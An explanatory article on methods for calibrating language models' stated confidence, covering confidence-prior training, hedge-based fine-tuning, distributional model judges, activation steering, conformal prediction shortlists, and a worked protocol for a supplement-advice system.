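In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers and confidence values it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, Wang and colleagues use the term *confidence prior* for the mix of confidence values that a model states before this training. Fewer than 5% of the answers they sampled from three reasoning models had a stated confidence below 50%.

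Training Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model had moved between a few high confidence values without learning to give lower ones to wrong answers. On a hard set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right and states a confidence of either 95% or 50%. If it states 50% only once in a hundred times, the push towards 50% is about 25 times weaker than if it stated both values equally often.

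Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

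Adding this step improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods the researchers tested. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, the calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on other tasks. Average accuracy rose slightly. The step takes considerable extra computation, since it requires sampling 50 answers per training question and running another round of training.

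The choice of examples can also make this kind of training fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would answer a question correctly across ten attempts. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on errors. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

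In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli put the missing questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled confidence values stayed at chance, so learning the answer format can't explain the gain. But the new model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22% of the answers it gave at 5% and 77% of those at 95%. On 85% of the training questions, the ten attempts had been all right or all wrong, so the examples contained few intermediate values. The method also requires an answer key, because the targets count right answers instead of measuring agreement.

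### Training on hedges and human ratings

Other methods train a model to express its uncertainty in words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. For each answer, they calculated what percentage of the others did not contradict it and added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% or "certain" for more than 90%. They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

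A score of 1 meant that the hedges matched the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 meant that they were unrelated to it. For OLMo 2 13B, the score was 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

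The method doesn't need an answer key, which makes it easy to apply but also limits it. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the training example will describe that answer as "certain". The hedges can therefore accurately reflect the model's consistency and still mislead readers about whether the answer is right.

Researchers can use the spread of people's ratings to train a model judge to give graded judgements. Suppose ten people rate an essay, and three give it a 3, six a 4 and one a 5. Ordinary training would teach the judge to answer 4. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead train the judge to assign probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% to those ratings. Their training reduces the KL divergence, a measure that grows as the judge's probabilities move away from the human shares.

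With only ten raters, those shares are rough estimates, so the researchers also train the judge to handle small distortions in them. They report that their judges matched human ratings better than commercial models and judges trained on single scores did. A judge trained this way reproduces any bias the raters share. If each rater had to choose one score, it also reproduces their habits for resolving doubt. Response sets would reveal those habits.

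### Steering stated confidence

Steering can also change a model's stated confidence, without further training. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question. They then applied the amount of steering that should produce that target, based on how steering had changed stated confidence on other questions. The model solved the problem and stated its confidence in separate runs, so steering did not interfere with its answer.

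On maths problems, steering reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. But each estimate was an average of 50 steered statements, which would take a lot of computation in everyday use. Steering may also be unnecessary, because software could simply display the probe's prediction. The main comparison leaves out that option, so it doesn't show whether steering improves on the probe alone.

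### Shortlists with a guarantee

When no answer is clearly the most probable, a system can return several. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to produce shortlists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a fact-checking model gives probabilities to "supports", "refutes" and "conflicting", and the developer wants the right label on the shortlist at least 90% of the time. The developer takes 99 past claims with known labels and sorts the probabilities the model gave the right labels from highest to lowest. The 90th value becomes the cutoff. If it is 20%, a new claim's shortlist contains every label with a probability of at least 20%.

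| | Supports | Conflicting | Refutes | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 95% | 3% | 2% | Supports |
| Claim B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Supports, conflicting |
| Claim C | 40% | 32% | 28% | All three |

The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If the model often gives the right label a very low probability, the cutoff will be low and the shortlists longer. But the new claims must resemble the past ones. The 90% is also an average over all claims, so shortlists with one label could be wrong 20% of the time if the longer ones almost always contained the right label.

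*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to model judges that choose the best of many responses. The system uses the past cases to decide how many of the judge's top-ranked responses to keep so that the one people prefer is usually among them. It then names a winner only if that response's lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains.

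The researchers set the required lead by calculating the highest error rate that is plausible given past cases. Suppose the permitted error rate is 10% and the judge made five errors in 100 past cases with a certain lead. With 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 10.2%, so that lead is not enough. With two errors, the upper limit would be about 6%, and the system could name a winner. If the shortlist and the final choice each have a permitted error rate of 10%, the winner should match people's preference at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

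Making a shortlist first makes the judge's confidence more informative. The researchers tested 20 confidence cutoffs to see whether higher cutoffs led to more agreement with people. When Qwen2.5-72B chose directly among 20 summaries, the higher cutoff gave less agreement in 34% of the pairs of cutoffs. With the two-step method, this figure was 4% for making the shortlist and 2% for choosing from it. The researchers also report that the two-step method named a winner more often than a one-step method.

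The 81% guarantee assumes that requiring a larger lead doesn't make the shortlist less reliable. The researchers' tests supported this assumption but did not prove it. The method also assumes that people have a single favourite, so it doesn't define a correct answer for a tie. Calibration requires many human labels, and the experiments used about 1,500 cases for each combination of dataset and number of candidates. The system certifies only that the winner probably matches human preference, not that the winner is accurate.

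### A protocol for one task

Suppose a pharmacy wants a language model to advise customers about supplements. The developer first writes a precise claim, such as "this supplement shortens colds by at least half a day on average". The model then reads the trials and states the probability that the claim is true, without giving a verdict. The developer can run the model five times and average the results, and could also try the 0–20 scale. Suppose the average is 80%.

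The developer next checks how often claims that the model rates 80% likely are true. This takes 400 similar claims that large trials have since settled, preferably after the model's training so that it can't have memorised the results. The developer gives the model only the earlier evidence, then uses half of the claims to learn a correction and the other half to test it. In the first half, the model rates 50 claims about 80% likely, and 30 of them are true, so the developer corrects 80% to 60%. In the second half, 31 of the 52 claims rated about 80% likely are true, which supports the correction. The two halves together contain about a hundred claims with that rating, so the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

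The system then asks what the customer stands to gain or lose and calculates their decision threshold. The message includes the verdict, the probability and the threshold:

| Customer's threshold | Message |
|---|---|
| 20% | Take it. It has about a 60% chance of working (50–70%), and for you it is worth taking above 20%. |
| 55% | This is a close call, slightly in favour of taking it. It has about a 60% chance of working (50–70%), and for you it is worth taking above 55%. |
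| 90% | Don't take it. It has about a 60% chance of working (50–70%), and for you it is worth taking only above 90%. |

The developer has to repeat the check after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of claim.
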